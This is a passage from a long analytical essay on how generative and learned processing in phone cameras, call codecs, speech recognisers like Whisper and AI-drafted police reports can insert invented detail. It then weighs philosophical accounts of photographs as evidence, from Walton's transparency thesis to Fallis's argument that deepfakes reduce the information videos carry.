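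Yi and Kim reduced these errors by using a speech recogniser in training to penalise output whose words had changed. Word errors fell from 3.04% to 1.45%, compared with 0.95% for uncompressed speech. *SPG-Codec* (2026) reports that a similar method cut invented speech sounds by roughly 26% at 1.5 kilobits per second. Both are research codecs. Microsoft introduced its Satin codec, which works from 6 kilobits per second, in Teams in 2021. Microsoft (2021) describes Satin as "AI powered", a term that could also apply to a codec that generates nothing. Microsoft tested Satin partly by whether people stayed on calls longer, which is a reasonable test of comfort but a poor test of whether every word came through.

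Google Meet's studio sound feature uses AI to recreate higher frequencies for Bluetooth headsets and people dialling in, according to Google (2024). Opus 1.6, from December 2025, can optionally do the same, but only for speech that already includes all frequencies up to 8 kilohertz. Its engineers argue that this range contains all the information that distinguishes one speech sound from another. They don't attempt to recreate the missing frequencies in ordinary telephone sound, because the results tend to be unreliable.

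### Faces on calls

A conventional video codec sends a full picture now and then, and in between it sends instructions for moving blocks of that picture, with corrections. Learned codecs replace some or all of this with neural networks, which have to fill in texture when the data rate is very low. A more radical method, which Nvidia demonstrated in 2020, sends one picture of the caller's face and then only the changing positions of points around the eyes, mouth and jaw. The receiver's software animates the picture to match. The points would capture a real smile, but the receiver might not see tears, because no point represents them.

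In *Hybrid Cinematography*, Tran, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) re-render film scenes from new camera angles. They say the underlying limit is that footage of an actor at one moment, however much the model has, doesn't record what the actor did at another. They add that nothing in the finished video distinguishes the recorded parts from the invented ones.

At least one product on the market rebuilds faces during video calls. Apple's Vision Pro headset covers the wearer's face, so it shows other callers an animated likeness driven by its sensors. Ordinary calls alter the picture much less. Microsoft's list of AI video features in Teams includes backgrounds, brightness, cropping and soft focus, but not face rebuilding. In Google Meet, users can turn on "studio look", which Google says corrects low light and poor webcams, and AI make-up, which is off by default according to Android Authority.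 A recording of an ordinary call is usually decent evidence of what someone's face did, but much weaker evidence of how their skin or the room behind them looked.

### The Xerox scanners

Office machines were putting clean-looking but wrong details into documents long before generative AI. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, the German computer scientist David Kriesel describes scanning a construction plan in July 2013. The scan showed one room's area as about 22 square metres and that of a much larger room next to it as 14. The paper plan was correct, and Kriesel had switched text recognition off, so the scanner only had to save a picture of the page. One model made the same errors every time, while another produced different numbers on each run. In a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85, and the error was noticed only because the figures should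 have been in ascending order.

Compression caused the errors. The scanners cut each page into small patches, grouped the ones that looked alike, and stored one patch per group to use wherever that group appeared. If the software grouped a small 6 with an 8, the saved page could show an 8 in both places. The false digit looked sharp because it was a picture of a real 8 from elsewhere on the page. An exact version of the method also stores the differences between each patch and its replacement so software can restore the original, but Xerox seems to have left that step out.

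Xerox's account changed over the following weeks. Its support staff didn't know that such substitutions could happen, and some were surprised to reproduce them. On 6 August a vice-president told Kriesel that the company did know, and that the manual warned about the problem for the compression setting called "normal". According to a correction to HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel*, Xerox said at that stage that users would have to change two settings to cause the problem. Kriesel then got wrong digits at the recommended setting. By 12 August Xerox had confirmed an eight-year-old bug that could alter numbers at every compression setting, and ten days later it began releasing patches for hundreds of thousands of machines. In 2015 Germany's federal office for information security banned the file format, JBIG2, for archives, although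 Kriesel blames the way Xerox used it and not the format itself.

The scanners copied each false digit from elsewhere on the page rather than generating it from a learned prior. As with a generative zoom on a number plate, the result was still a clear character that could be wrong. The false digits had no smudges to make readers suspicious, so the bug went unreported for eight years.

Kriesel goes too far in arguing that, because nobody can prove which characters were on the paper, the reused patches have no legal value even where they are correct. A scanned 8 is still good evidence that the original wasn't a 1, though it is much weaker evidence that the original wasn't a 6.

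### Transcripts and police reports

A transcript replaces the recording with a description of it. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, combines a network that encodes sound with a language model that writes the text. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains that when the sound is weak or absent, the language model keeps producing likely text, such as "thank you for watching".

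Zolkepli recounts the best-known measurement, from 2024, in which Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research archive on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for instance because they added violence or implied false authority. Transcripts of speakers who paused for longer contained more inventions.

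Later tests used sound without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Barański and colleagues that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such clips. In September 2026 Zolkepli found that the same model produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise and 97.0% of 600 music clips. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports rates between 63% and 95%, depending on the sound collection. Newer recognisers have the same fault. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) measured a rate of 25.2% for both Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR on another set of noise-only files.

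The 1% is a share of transcripts of real speech, while the higher figures are shares of clips whose correct transcript was blank, so the difference doesn't mean Whisper got sixty times worse between 2024 and 2026. The rate also depends on what counts as text. Counting a lone full stop raises Zolkepli's figure from 61.9% to 100%. Many services also run a voice detector first, which helps. Zolkepli found failures in 0.41% of clips from a collection cut to contain only speech, but in 54.70% of clips from uncut YouTube sound. A recording from a body camera left running through traffic and silence is probably closer to the uncut YouTube sound.

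Training a speech recogniser to output nothing when no one is speaking can make it miss real speech. One Malay version of Whisper produced words on only 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but it recovered 41.1% of phrases that people had spoken, compared with 69.8% for the standard model. Zolkepli improved both figures, to 2.4% and 82.7%, by also training on recordings of people saying the phrases that Whisper tends to output when no one has said them.

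*Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) found that Whisper transcribed body-camera footage of routine traffic stops well but repeated phrases or missed key details in chaotic scenes. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, used 27 published British recordings to test systems that describe the video as well as the sound. The best system got only 5.7% of words wrong, but it missed 27.7% of utterances or gave them to the wrong kind of speaker, such as an officer instead of a member of the public. A transcript can therefore have nearly every word right and still attribute a threat to the wrong person. The footage also didn't support 13.6% of the events the system reported. Police don't use these systems, and the recordings were mostly of severe incidents that news outlets had published, so the rates may not hold for routine work.

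Some police forces use AI to turn body-camera sound into written reports. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells Draft One, which writes a narrative for the officer to review. Anchorage police tried it for three months and dropped it because it didn't save time, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). In Michigan, a small but growing number of departments use AI for reports, according to KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026).

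Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) mentions a draft report in Utah that said an officer had turned into a frog. The error became a joke, and nobody was likely to believe it. The microphone had accurately recorded a film playing in the background, but the software treated the film as part of the incident.

Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, give a more worrying example from a trial by Hertfordshire police in England. A witness statement drafted by AI included the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", but nobody in the interview had described the woman. An officer could catch that only by remembering the interview well or checking the recording. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that officers won't remember whole conversations and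 that checking the audio takes a long time. The system in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) leaves blanks that the officer has to fill in. This makes it harder to skip reading the draft, but it doesn't ensure that the officer checks the sentences around the blanks.

A drafted report has an advantage over a processed call because the recording still exists if the police keep it. But readers may trust the report as much as they would the recording. Mustafa and Husain warn that automatic labels can make a contested police account look objective.

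### How much captured media is generated?

The evidence supports the claim that some kind of learned processing is very common in captured media, but not that nearly all such media now passes through generative processing. The Opus engineers call learned speech enhancement "ubiquitous", though that is their impression and not a measurement. Processing that fills in missing detail is mostly optional, experimental or limited to poor conditions.

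| Medium | Learned processing | Generative processing | Default or optional | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone photographs | Common on recent phones | At extreme zoom on some models | Automatic above 30x on recent Pixel Pro phones | Those Pixels also save a non-generative version |
| Call sound | Noise removal | Short gap-filling in Teams; recreated high frequencies in Meet | Noise removal and gap-filling are defaults in Teams | Usually discarded |
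| Neural speech codecs | Yes | Yes, at very low data rates | Mostly research | Usually discarded |
| Call video | Lighting, backgrounds | Face rebuilding, rare outside research | Mostly optional | Usually discarded |
| Xerox scans | None | None, but compression replaced digits | Possible at factory settings | Paper, if someone kept it |
| Transcripts and drafted reports | Yes | Yes, a language model writes the text | Optional | Recording, if someone kept it |

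Measuring the generative share would require data on how often each feature runs and how much it changes the recording. Microsoft's announcements about Teams include complaint rates and call lengths, but not how many calls contain invented sound. Even a small share could matter a good deal, because generative processing tends to start when the subject is distant or the connection is failing, and people are more likely to dispute what a recording shows when it was made in such conditions.

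## The view that we see through photographs

Many recordings contain no generated detail, so an account of why recordings count as evidence has to work for ordinary photographs before it can help with a zoomed number plate. The boldest account is the transparency thesis, which Walton defended in *Transparent Pictures* (1984). In a passage that Cohen and Meskin quote, he says that in looking at old photographs "we see, quite literally, our dead relatives themselves". He thinks a camera is an aid to sight. Mirrors let us see round corners, telescopes let us see distant things, and photographs let us see things that are far away or long gone. He doesn't mean that photographs fool us into thinking our relatives are in the room, or that a photograph is a good substitute for a person.

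Walton's view, if correct, easily explains why police prefer a photograph to a sketch. A resident's photograph lets the officers see the car instead of relying on the resident's account of it, which is all a sketch gives them.

### Walton's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We see a thing if our visual experience depends on it in the right way. The experience would have been different if the thing had been different, whatever anyone else believed about it, and the things we are apt to confuse are things that really look alike.
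2. Photographs give us visual experiences that depend on their subjects in this way.
3. So we see the subjects of photographs through the photographs.

The first condition is that what a photograph shows depends on the scene, whatever the photographer believes is there. *The Return of Photographs as Genuine Prostheses* (De Asis, 2008) illustrates this with hallucination. A painter who hallucinates will paint the hallucination, but a photographer who hallucinates will still get a picture of whatever was in front of the lens. The philosopher Gregory Currie calls this relation "natural dependence".

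Walton needed the condition about confusion because natural dependence alone doesn't distinguish photographs from mechanically produced descriptions. He imagined a machine that registers the light from a scene and prints a description of it. The description depends on the scene and on nobody's beliefs, yet Walton thought it obvious that we don't see a house by reading the word "house". He explained the difference by the mistakes we are likely to make. A reader might mistake "house" for "horse" or "hearse" because the words are similar, but someone looking at a house, or at a photograph of one, is more likely to mistake it for a barn. Photographs therefore preserve the similarities that lead us to confuse things in ordinary sight, while descriptions replace them with similarities between words.

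Edwin Martin raised a related objection, which Walton takes up in *Looking Again through Photographs*. Earthquakes cause seismograph traces and feet cause footprints as mechanically as objects cause photographs, but we don't see the earthquake in the trace. The condition about confusion seems to exclude the seismograph, since earthquakes that looked alike to a bystander could leave quite different traces. The footprint is harder to exclude, because boots with similar soles leave similar prints. Walton might have to accept that we see the sole of the boot through the print, or add another condition.

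Magnus (2023) points out in *Generative AI and photographic transparency* that Walton calls mechanical causation only "part of what it is to see something". Photographs could therefore have everything Walton describes and still lack something that sight requires.

### Does sight have to tell us where things are?

Currie and Noël Carroll, a philosopher of film, proposed the best-known candidate for what is missing, which is information about where the object is in relation to the viewer. When I see a cup on the table, I see it as being in front of me. When I look at a photograph of Abraham Lincoln, I can tell where the photograph is, but I can't tell from it where Lincoln is in relation to me. Carroll concluded that we don't literally see an object unless we know, at least roughly, where it is in the space we inhabit.

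Walton replied in 1997 with two cases about a carnation. In one, a viewer looks at the flower through a long series of mirrors, without knowing how many there are or how they are angled, and so has no idea which direction the flower is in. Everyone in this debate agrees that we see things in a single mirror, and it would be odd if adding more mirrors turned seeing into something else. In the other case, the carnation is straight ahead, but the viewer suspects there are mirrors around and so doesn't know where it is. Currie accepted that the viewer doesn't see the carnation through the series of mirrors. Cohen and Meskin think he would have to say the same about the flower straight ahead, which is much harder to believe.

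Yetter-Chappell (2017), in *Seeing through eyes, mirrors, shadows and pictures*, offers a stranger case against Currie and Carroll. Suppose you have prosthetic eyes that send signals wirelessly to your brain, and you take them off at night. A friend steals them as a joke and leaves them on a kitchen table. When you wake up, you don't know where anything in view is relative to your body, but it seems wrong to say that you have gone blind, because you are seeing somebody's kitchen.

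Cohen and Meskin try to save the objection by removing belief from it, because they think beliefs are too easily lost to be a condition of sight. A sceptical argument might persuade someone to give up every belief about where a carnation is, but that person would still see it. They propose that we see a thing only if the process that produces our visual experience carries information about where the thing is in relation to us. As in their thermometer example, "information" means a probabilistic link that holds whatever anyone thinks.

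A series of mirrors passes this test because moving the carnation would change the reflection, even if the viewer couldn't work out the carnation's position from it. Photographs fail because if you carry a picture of your grandmother across a room, her position relative to you changes but the picture doesn't. Cohen and Meskin apply the test to types of process rather than single uses, so an occasional lapse doesn't make mirrors fail. They argue that live video also fails, because someone could move the monitor twenty feet on a longer cable without changing the picture.

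This repair deals with the carnation but has other problems. Nanay (2010), in *Transparency and Sensorimotor Contingencies*, points out that people looking at a single point of light in a dark room judge it to be about 60 centimetres away, whatever the real distance. Their visual experience carries no information about how far away the light is, but surely they see it. De Asis imagines a woman named Arianne whose helmet covers her eyes and has a screen inside that shows live pictures from a camera on the outside. If she turns right, the tree ahead of her moves to the left of the screen, so the pictures carry information about where the tree is. De Asis argues that since the helmet uses a camera, Cohen and Meskin can't exclude the whole camera process.

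They could reply that a camera fixed to the viewer's head is a different type of process from a camera whose pictures can go anywhere. That seems fair, but it makes the result depend on how we sort processes into types, and their test gives no rule for sorting them.

Nanay suggests a weaker condition that avoids the trouble with the point of light. I see something only if there is at least one way I could move that would continuously change my view of it. Walking towards a star would eventually make it look bigger, even though nobody can walk that far. Moving around a photograph of a star changes my view of the paper but not of the star. Arianne's helmet passes this test and an ordinary photograph fails it, which is probably what most people would expect.

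Yetter-Chappell, by contrast, argues in a series of small steps that we literally see things through photographs. We see things in mirrors, and a phone app that uses the front camera as a mirror preserves the same information. A delay in the app makes no difference, since starlight takes much longer to reach us. It also doesn't matter that a photograph is still, because someone who glimpses a murderer in a single flash of lightning has seen the murderer. Yetter-Chappell concludes that we see both Kennedy and Khrushchev through a photograph of them shaking hands. Yetter-Chappell also denies that it matters whether the process that produces an image involves somebody's beliefs, and concludes that we can see things through some paintings as well.

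That last step would be awkward for Walton, because if we see through careful paintings too, seeing can't explain why a photograph should count for more than a sketch. Cohen and Meskin say that the transparency thesis has convinced few people. It still has defenders, including Mizrahi (2021), who argues in *Seeing Through Photographs* that photography is a visual medium in the way that air, glass and mirrors are. Magnus is unsure whether "seeing" is the right word for what we do with photographs, but thinks the question is mainly about wording.

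### Evidence without seeing

Photographs lose little as evidence if we don't literally see their subjects through them. Carroll and Currie object to the claim that we do because a photograph doesn't show viewers where its subject is in relation to them. But an investigator needs to know where the car was in relation to the street, not in relation to the person looking at the photograph. The objection also doesn't challenge natural dependence, which distinguishes the resident's photograph from a sketch. Nanay similarly treats what photographs prove as separate from what it is like to look at them.

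Something can be good evidence of an object even when nobody would say that we see the object through it. Currie imagines two clocks with a mechanical link that keeps their hands in step. Looking at one tells you what the other shows, but it is odd to say that you see the other clock. Walton replied that the positions of the hands are too thin a connection, and that we would see one clock through the other if the connection were rich enough. *The Particularity of Photographic Experience* (Jagnow 2023) discusses a 3D printer that scans a dog and makes a copy accurate in shape and colour. Someone looking at the copy does not see the dog, but if the dog had since disappeared, the copy would be excellent evidence of what the dog looked like. Even the descriptions from Walton's printing machine would be good evidence if they were reliable.

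We can also see something and get its details wrong. Yetter-Chappell mentions a straight stick that looks bent in water, and a deer in fog whose antlers we can't make out. In Jagnow's example, we see a grey dog even though distance and dim light make it look like a black dot. So even if Walton is right, and an officer looking at the resident's zoomed photograph literally sees the car, the officer may read the wrong number off its plate.

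Walton noted that viewers have to assume "that no monkey business was involved in the processing". In the 1980s, such interference would have required someone to retouch a print or combine two negatives. That person would usually have had some idea of what the result should show, so changes to the picture tended to reflect somebody's beliefs. Generative processing can change a picture without anyone having an idea of what the result should show.

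### A generated picture of Lincoln

To show how far natural dependence can extend, Magnus asked Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written prompts, for a historically accurate portrait of Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat. The result was a recognisable Lincoln with something like a pom-pom on the back of his head. Hardly anyone would accept that we see Lincoln through this picture in the way Walton thinks we see him through a photograph from 1861, but it is surprisingly hard to say why not.

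Magnus's beliefs about Lincoln's face had no effect on the picture, because Magnus only typed a prompt and the program did the rest. The face came from the training data, which included photographs of Lincoln. It doesn't seem to matter that these photographs influenced the picture indirectly. In the 1890s, *McClure's Magazine* published a printed reproduction of a photograph of a daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph, of the young Lincoln. If we can see him through the daguerreotype, we can also see him through the copies. The generated picture seems to depend on Lincoln independently of anyone's beliefs about him. Magnus argues that if Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the training photographs would have shown it, and the nose in the generated portrait would look different.

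Magnus considers several ways to avoid the conclusion that we see Lincoln through the generated picture, and finds most of them inadequate. People often refine a generated image over many rounds, so their beliefs affect the result, but this picture was the program's first attempt. The engineers who built the program had beliefs about algorithms and data sets, not about Lincoln's appearance. The training data probably included paintings of him, but someone could train a generator on photographs alone, and it would still be odd to say that we saw Lincoln through its output.

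Magnus accepts the solution based on Walton's condition about confusion. An image generator of this sort is roughly Walton's printing machine in reverse, and because it starts from words, its mistakes depend on the wording. When Magnus misspelled the name as "Ehbruham Lynkon", the program produced a man who looked little like Lincoln. In an earlier blog post, *AI can’t let me see Karl Marx* (2022), Magnus reports that the generator Midjourney reliably drew Marx when given the correct name. For "Karl Marks" it produced, among other things, a street scene, a jar of ointment and a bird on a door knob. Someone who saw Marx in person would not mistake him for a jar or a bird. Magnus concludes that generated images are less transparent than photographs, without deciding whether photographs are fully transparent.

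This is a difference between photographs and images made from written prompts, but it doesn't seem to be the one that matters for evidence. Suppose a generator took a small, blurred portrait of Lincoln as its prompt instead of his name. Spelling mistakes would no longer affect the result, but its picture of Lincoln in a hat would be no better as evidence of what he wore, because it would still have no connection with any particular occasion. A missing nose would show up in the generated portrait because it would have appeared in many photographs. But if Lincoln had a bruise on his cheek for one week in 1861, a photograph from that week would show it, and the generated portrait almost certainly wouldn't.

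### What the details of a zoomed photograph depend on

Magnus wrote about image generators, so applying the argument to cameras extends it. A phone with a generative zoom easily meets Walton's condition about belief, and it can also meet his condition about confusion, even when its output is wrong. When Masud and colleagues' upscaling model turned "GQB" into "608", each wrong character resembled the one it replaced, and a person with poor eyesight might make the same mistakes. Magnus's test would catch some errors by upscalers that rely on words, such as SeeSR, whose own captions can cause errors. But it would miss the errors most likely to deceive someone reading a number plate.

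A better test comes from looking again at what it means for the scene to have been different. In later work that Magnus quotes, Walton says that photographs depend on their objects even if we hold fixed "the beliefs and other mental states of the photographer (and anyone else)". With a camera that uses a learned prior, we also have to hold fixed what the model learned in training. We can write the content of one detail in the picture as

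$$r = g(y(s), \theta)$$

Here s is the corresponding detail of the scene at the moment of capture, such as the third character on the plate, and y(s) is the data the camera captures when the scene has that detail. Training has already fixed the model's weights, θ, and g is the processing that turns data and weights into the finished detail r. To test whether r depends on this scene, we change s, keep θ the same, and see whether r changes. If an 8 and a B would have produced the same captured data, r doesn't change. A diffusion model may give a different r on each run, but that variation doesn't depend on the scene either.

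If we instead change θ by supposing that the plates in the training data had another style of lettering, the invented characters would look different. They therefore depend on how plates usually look, not on what is on this one. Magnus's argument about the nose also changes θ, since a lifelong difference in Lincoln's face would have changed the photographs from which the program learned. So the generated portrait depends on Lincoln, but not on anything he did on a particular day.

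The distinction is easy to miss with the moon, because the craters a phone adds from its training are mostly correct. If the moon had always had different craters, the training photographs would have been different, and so would the phone's picture. But if a meteorite had made a new crater last night, too small for the phone's lens to resolve, the AI-sharpened picture would show the old surface in its place. An astronomer could not use that part of the picture to tell whether anything had struck the moon.

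A single picture can contain some details that depend on the scene and others that depend more on training. In the Pixel owners' photographs of the lunar eclipse, the curved edge of the Earth's shadow was large enough for the camera to capture and depended on when someone pressed the shutter. The finest surface texture may have owed much more to training. People who draw by hand also mix the two kinds of detail. Abell contrasts an artist who tries to draw a particular mountain accurately with one who faces the same mountain but uses a formula for drawing mountains. If the mountain were different, only the accurate drawing would have to change. Abell adds that painting over a photograph can also stop its details from depending on the scene. Generative processing is rather like an artist who draws accurately but uses the formula wherever the light is too poor.

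For a photograph to serve as evidence, the feature that someone wants to use has to depend on the scene, but every pixel need not depend on it separately. Mizrahi, in a passage that Magnus quotes, describes the pixels of a digital photograph as "individually correlated" with properties of the light that the lens selects. Taken literally, this is not quite true even of conventional digital cameras, because demosaicing estimates some colour values. These estimates rarely matter, because what people want to know from a photograph usually spans many pixels, and demosaicing seldom turns one letter into another.

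Invented details can still be right more often than chance, which makes them tempting to rely on. Suppose the third character on 70% of plates in some area is an E and on the other 30% an F, and the captured pixels fit both equally well. A model that has learned this pattern might print a crisp E every time. It would be right 70% of the time, but the odds of an E would still be 7 to 3, the same as before anyone took the picture. An officer who already knew these odds and treated the crisp E as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would arrive at odds of about 23 to 1, because they would have counted the same background knowledge twice, once from memory and once from the picture.

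Even so, the picture is still of the same car. Jagnow argues that in a conventional photograph we see the particular object that was in front of the camera, because light from that object supplied the information in the picture. This holds even if the object looks nothing like itself in the picture, as with the grey dog that appears as a black dot. Jagnow limits the argument to conventional photographs, but it seems to apply to the zoomed car too. The process started with light from this car, and the picture gets this car's plate wrong. Viewers may therefore be right that they are looking at the car from that evening, and may take this as a reason to trust the plate number as well.

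Someone who accepts the transparency thesis can say something similar. Walton discusses photographs that combine several negatives, and Magnus takes Walton's view to imply that in a composite of Lincoln and a hat, we see both Lincoln and the hat, but we don't see Lincoln wearing it. By the same reasoning, we might see the car through the zoomed photograph without seeing the characters on its plate. The composite is better in one respect, because its hat was real, while the characters in the zoomed photograph were invented. Yetter-Chappell's series of steps doesn't extend to the invented characters either, because the mirror app counts as an aid to sight only if it preserves the information in the incoming light.

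Walton's argument therefore still supports using AI-processed photographs as evidence, but only one feature at a time.

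## The view that a recording is evidence because it carries information

A photograph can give us information about a car even if we don't literally see the car through it, much as a thermometer gives us information about a room. Cohen and Meskin, who rejected Walton's thesis because photographs don't show where things are in relation to the viewer, base their account on this comparison. They think photographs have special weight as evidence because they carry information about how things look, and because viewers believe that photographs as a type carry such information.

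### What Cohen and Meskin propose

Most ways of finding out how something looks work only from certain places. A mirror shows us a carnation only while the flower, the mirror and our eyes line up, so whenever it shows us how the flower looks, it also carries information about where the flower is. With a photograph, police can examine the resident's picture of the car at a station miles from the street, long after the car has gone. Cohen and Meskin therefore call photographs "spatially agnostic informants". They regard the advantage as practical. A photograph gives us less information than a mirror, because it leaves out location, but we can use it in many situations where a mirror would be no help. A camera on a timer can even record a place where nobody was looking, whereas an accurate drawing needs someone to have seen the subject.

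An accurate portrait also shows how a person looks without showing where they are, yet people give portraits less weight as evidence than photographs. Cohen and Meskin explain this by how viewers classify pictures. Viewers usually recognise a photograph as a photograph, and they believe that photographs in general carry visual information. They usually recognise an accurate portrait only as a painting, and because they know that paintings in general can be inaccurate, they have no reason to think the portrait is good evidence, even if it is. Birdwatchers do rely on the illustrations in bird guides to identify birds, because they recognise the style and expect accuracy from it.

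Cavedon-Taylor objected that this account mixes two incompatible ideas of value, one that depends on the picture and one that depends on the viewer. Cohen and Meskin reply in *Photography and Its Epistemic Values* that nobody finds it incoherent to value a belief both because it is true and because the person holding it has good reasons. The reply seems right, and having two conditions is useful because either can fail without the other. The Pixel owners who posted rebuilt pictures of the eclipse still trusted photographs as a type, although some details in their pictures carried little information. When someone dismisses a genuine video as a fake, the video carries information but the viewer doesn't trust it.

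Cohen and Meskin thought the status of photographs could change. They wrote in 2004 that it depended partly on photographers' habit of not manipulating their pictures, and that cheap digital editing might change viewers' attitudes. They were thinking of changes that people make after taking a picture. A phone with generative zoom can reduce the information in a photograph even when its owner only presses the shutter and doesn't edit the picture afterward.

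They also say that accurate machine-made drawings would be worth as much as photographs if people came to recognise them as a type. So on their account, we need to know how much information a heavily processed zoom picture carries, and whether viewers have a realistic idea of that. We don't need to decide whether it is still a photograph.

### What it means to carry information

Cohen and Meskin take their notion of information from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who published a book on the subject in 1981. *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske’s Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a blog post, quotes his definition, under which a signal r carries the information that s is F if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and the receiver's background knowledge k, but less than 1 given k alone. Background knowledge can make a large difference. If an officer already knows that the car belongs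 to one of two suspects, whose plates begin with Q and W, a photograph that shows only the first letter of the plate can establish whose car it is.

In *Knowledge and the flow of information*, a summary of his book, Dretske (1983) characterises knowledge as belief that information produces. He had a good reason to insist on a probability of 1, because he wanted information to survive copying. If a print carries the information on a negative, and the negative carries information about a scene, then the print should carry that information about the scene too. With a lower threshold, such as 95%, each copy could meet the threshold even though a long series of copies did not.

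But almost nothing in practice raises a probability to 1. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, called the requirement a mistake, though not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. Stegmann's *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* lists several others who found it too strong, including Cohen and Meskin. If we apply it strictly, an ordinary photograph of a number plate carries no information about the plate as long as there is any chance of a misreading, so a generative zoom can't make it carry less.

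Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studies how signals get their meaning, gave a less strict definition in 2010. A signal carries information about a state of the world if it raises or lowers the probability of that state. Skyrms measures the amount of information as the logarithm of the ratio between the state's probability after the signal and its probability before. A signal that doubles a state's probability carries one bit of information in favour of that state.

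Using probabilities also helps with a difficulty about counterfactual dependence. Cohen and Meskin went on to define information through counterfactuals, and *Shell games, information, and counterfactuals* (2008) objects that such a definition misses some genuine cases of information transmission. Image generators raise another problem for it. If a diffusion model generates a character partly at random, we often can't say whether a different plate would have led to a different picture. We can still say how much more likely the picture is to show an 8 when the plate has an 8, which is what an investigator needs to know.

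Dretske also explains why pictures are so rich in information. If I tell you that a cup has coffee in it, you learn nothing else about the cup, but a photograph shows you the coffee along with roughly how much there is and the shape of the cup. Similarly, a witness can say that a car had a number plate without saying what was on it, but a sharp picture of the plate has to show particular characters. A picture can leave the characters open only by being blurred or incomplete, so software that removes the blur has to choose a character, even where the data don't support any choice.

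### How fakes weaken genuine videos

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis used Skyrms's ideas to argue that fabricated videos reduce how much information videos carry to viewers. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) reported an early version of the argument. People have trusted video partly because, unlike a sketch or a spoken statement, it was expensive and slow to fake, and that reason no longer holds when fakes are cheap.

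In Fallis's version of the definition, a video R carries the information that an event S happened if R is more probable when S happened than when it didn't:

$$P(R \mid S) > P(R \mid \text{not-}S)$$

For Fallis, the amount of information is the likelihood ratio, which is the left side divided by the right. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022) notes that this isn't exactly how Skyrms defined information, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

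Suppose there is a 1% chance that a politician took a bribe at a particular meeting. If the politician did, there is a 50% chance that a video of it will appear, since somebody may have been filming. If the politician didn't, there is a 0.1% chance that a convincing video will appear anyway. The likelihood ratio is 500, which moves the odds from 1 to 99 to about 5 to 1. Someone who sees the video should be about 83% confident that the politician took the bribe.

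Now suppose fakes become easy to make, and the chance of a convincing video of a bribe that never happened rises from 0.001 to 0.05. The likelihood ratio falls to 10, and the same video supports only about 9% confidence that the bribe happened. By Skyrms's measure, the video used to carry about 6.4 bits in favour of the bribe and now carries about 3.2. Even a genuine video loses most of its value as evidence, because the viewer can't distinguish it from the fakes.

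Fallis compares this with the bands of a coral snake, which are a warning that it is venomous. The warning becomes less reliable if harmless snakes with similar bands move into the area, even if the coral snake itself doesn't change. Cavedon-Taylor explains that Fallis is worried about people failing to form true beliefs as well as forming false ones. Viewers who know about deepfakes may not believe a genuine video, and even those who do may have less justification for believing it.

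These figures treat all videos of the bribe as equivalent, but viewers usually know something about where a video came from. For example, a video might reach them through either a news agency that checks footage or an anonymous account. The totals in this table are the same as before, 0.5 and 0.05, but most of the fakes come from the anonymous account.

| Where the video appears | Chance if the bribe happened | Chance if it didn't | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after seeing it |
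|---|---|---|---|---|
| News agency | 0.3 | 0.0005 | 600 | About 86% |
| Anonymous account only | 0.2 | 0.0495 | About 4 | About 4% |
| Source unknown | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | About 9% |

A viewer who considers the source loses no information when the video comes from the agency. Fallis is right that fakes reduce the information in videos as a whole, but they mainly affect videos from sources that fakers can easily use or imitate. Viewers can therefore protect themselves by considering the source, as long as the agency's checks keep up with the fakes.

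Harris (2022) argues in *Real Fakes* that the damage is limited in other ways. Fake videos of politicians using slurs shouldn't make us doubt a video of a friend's birthday party, because hardly anyone would fake that. A fake also has to be convincing, and what convinces a novice may not convince an expert, just as someone who studies snakes can still tell harmless ones from venomous ones. But Harris doesn't think a fake has to exist already to do damage. If someone would probably have faked the bribe video, a viewer who happens to see a genuine one may still fail to gain knowledge from it.

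*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* accepts that fakes reduce information but denies that this makes them a serious threat. One reason is that trusting a signal can be worthwhile even if it is often false. A bee wastes a little time if it visits a flower without pollen, but it would starve if it ignored flowers. Similarly, if most fake videos showed cats doing funny things, people would do well to keep believing videos and accept some errors about cats. This argument may hold for video in general, but it is weaker in court, where believing one false plate number could mean convicting the wrong person.

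The other reason is that photography has safeguards against fakes. Photographers and their subjects often want accurate pictures, an honest photograph is easier to make than a convincing fake, and cameras work automatically, which limits how far anyone can interfere. When *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* appeared in 2022, a good deepfake still took editing skill, a suitable processor and a large amount of footage. This is mostly no longer true, so the argument that fakes are harder to make is now much weaker.

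Generative processing in a camera bypasses these safeguards even when nobody is trying to fake anything. Some phones add invented detail by default at high zoom, so it takes the user no extra effort. Automatic operation protects the information in a picture only if the automatic steps preserve it, and a model that replaces unclear characters doesn't. Knowing the source doesn't help much either. The resident who photographed the car may be honest, and the police may be certain the picture came from the resident's phone, but neither fact makes the plate number more reliable. The police would have to know how far the phone was zoomed in, how good the light was, and what the software does to small text.

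Fallis's argument also applies to parts of a single picture. If viewers can't tell the invented characters on a license plate from the recorded ones, the invented ones make the recorded ones less informative, just as harmless snakes that look venomous make a venomous snake's appearance a weaker warning.

### What processing cannot add

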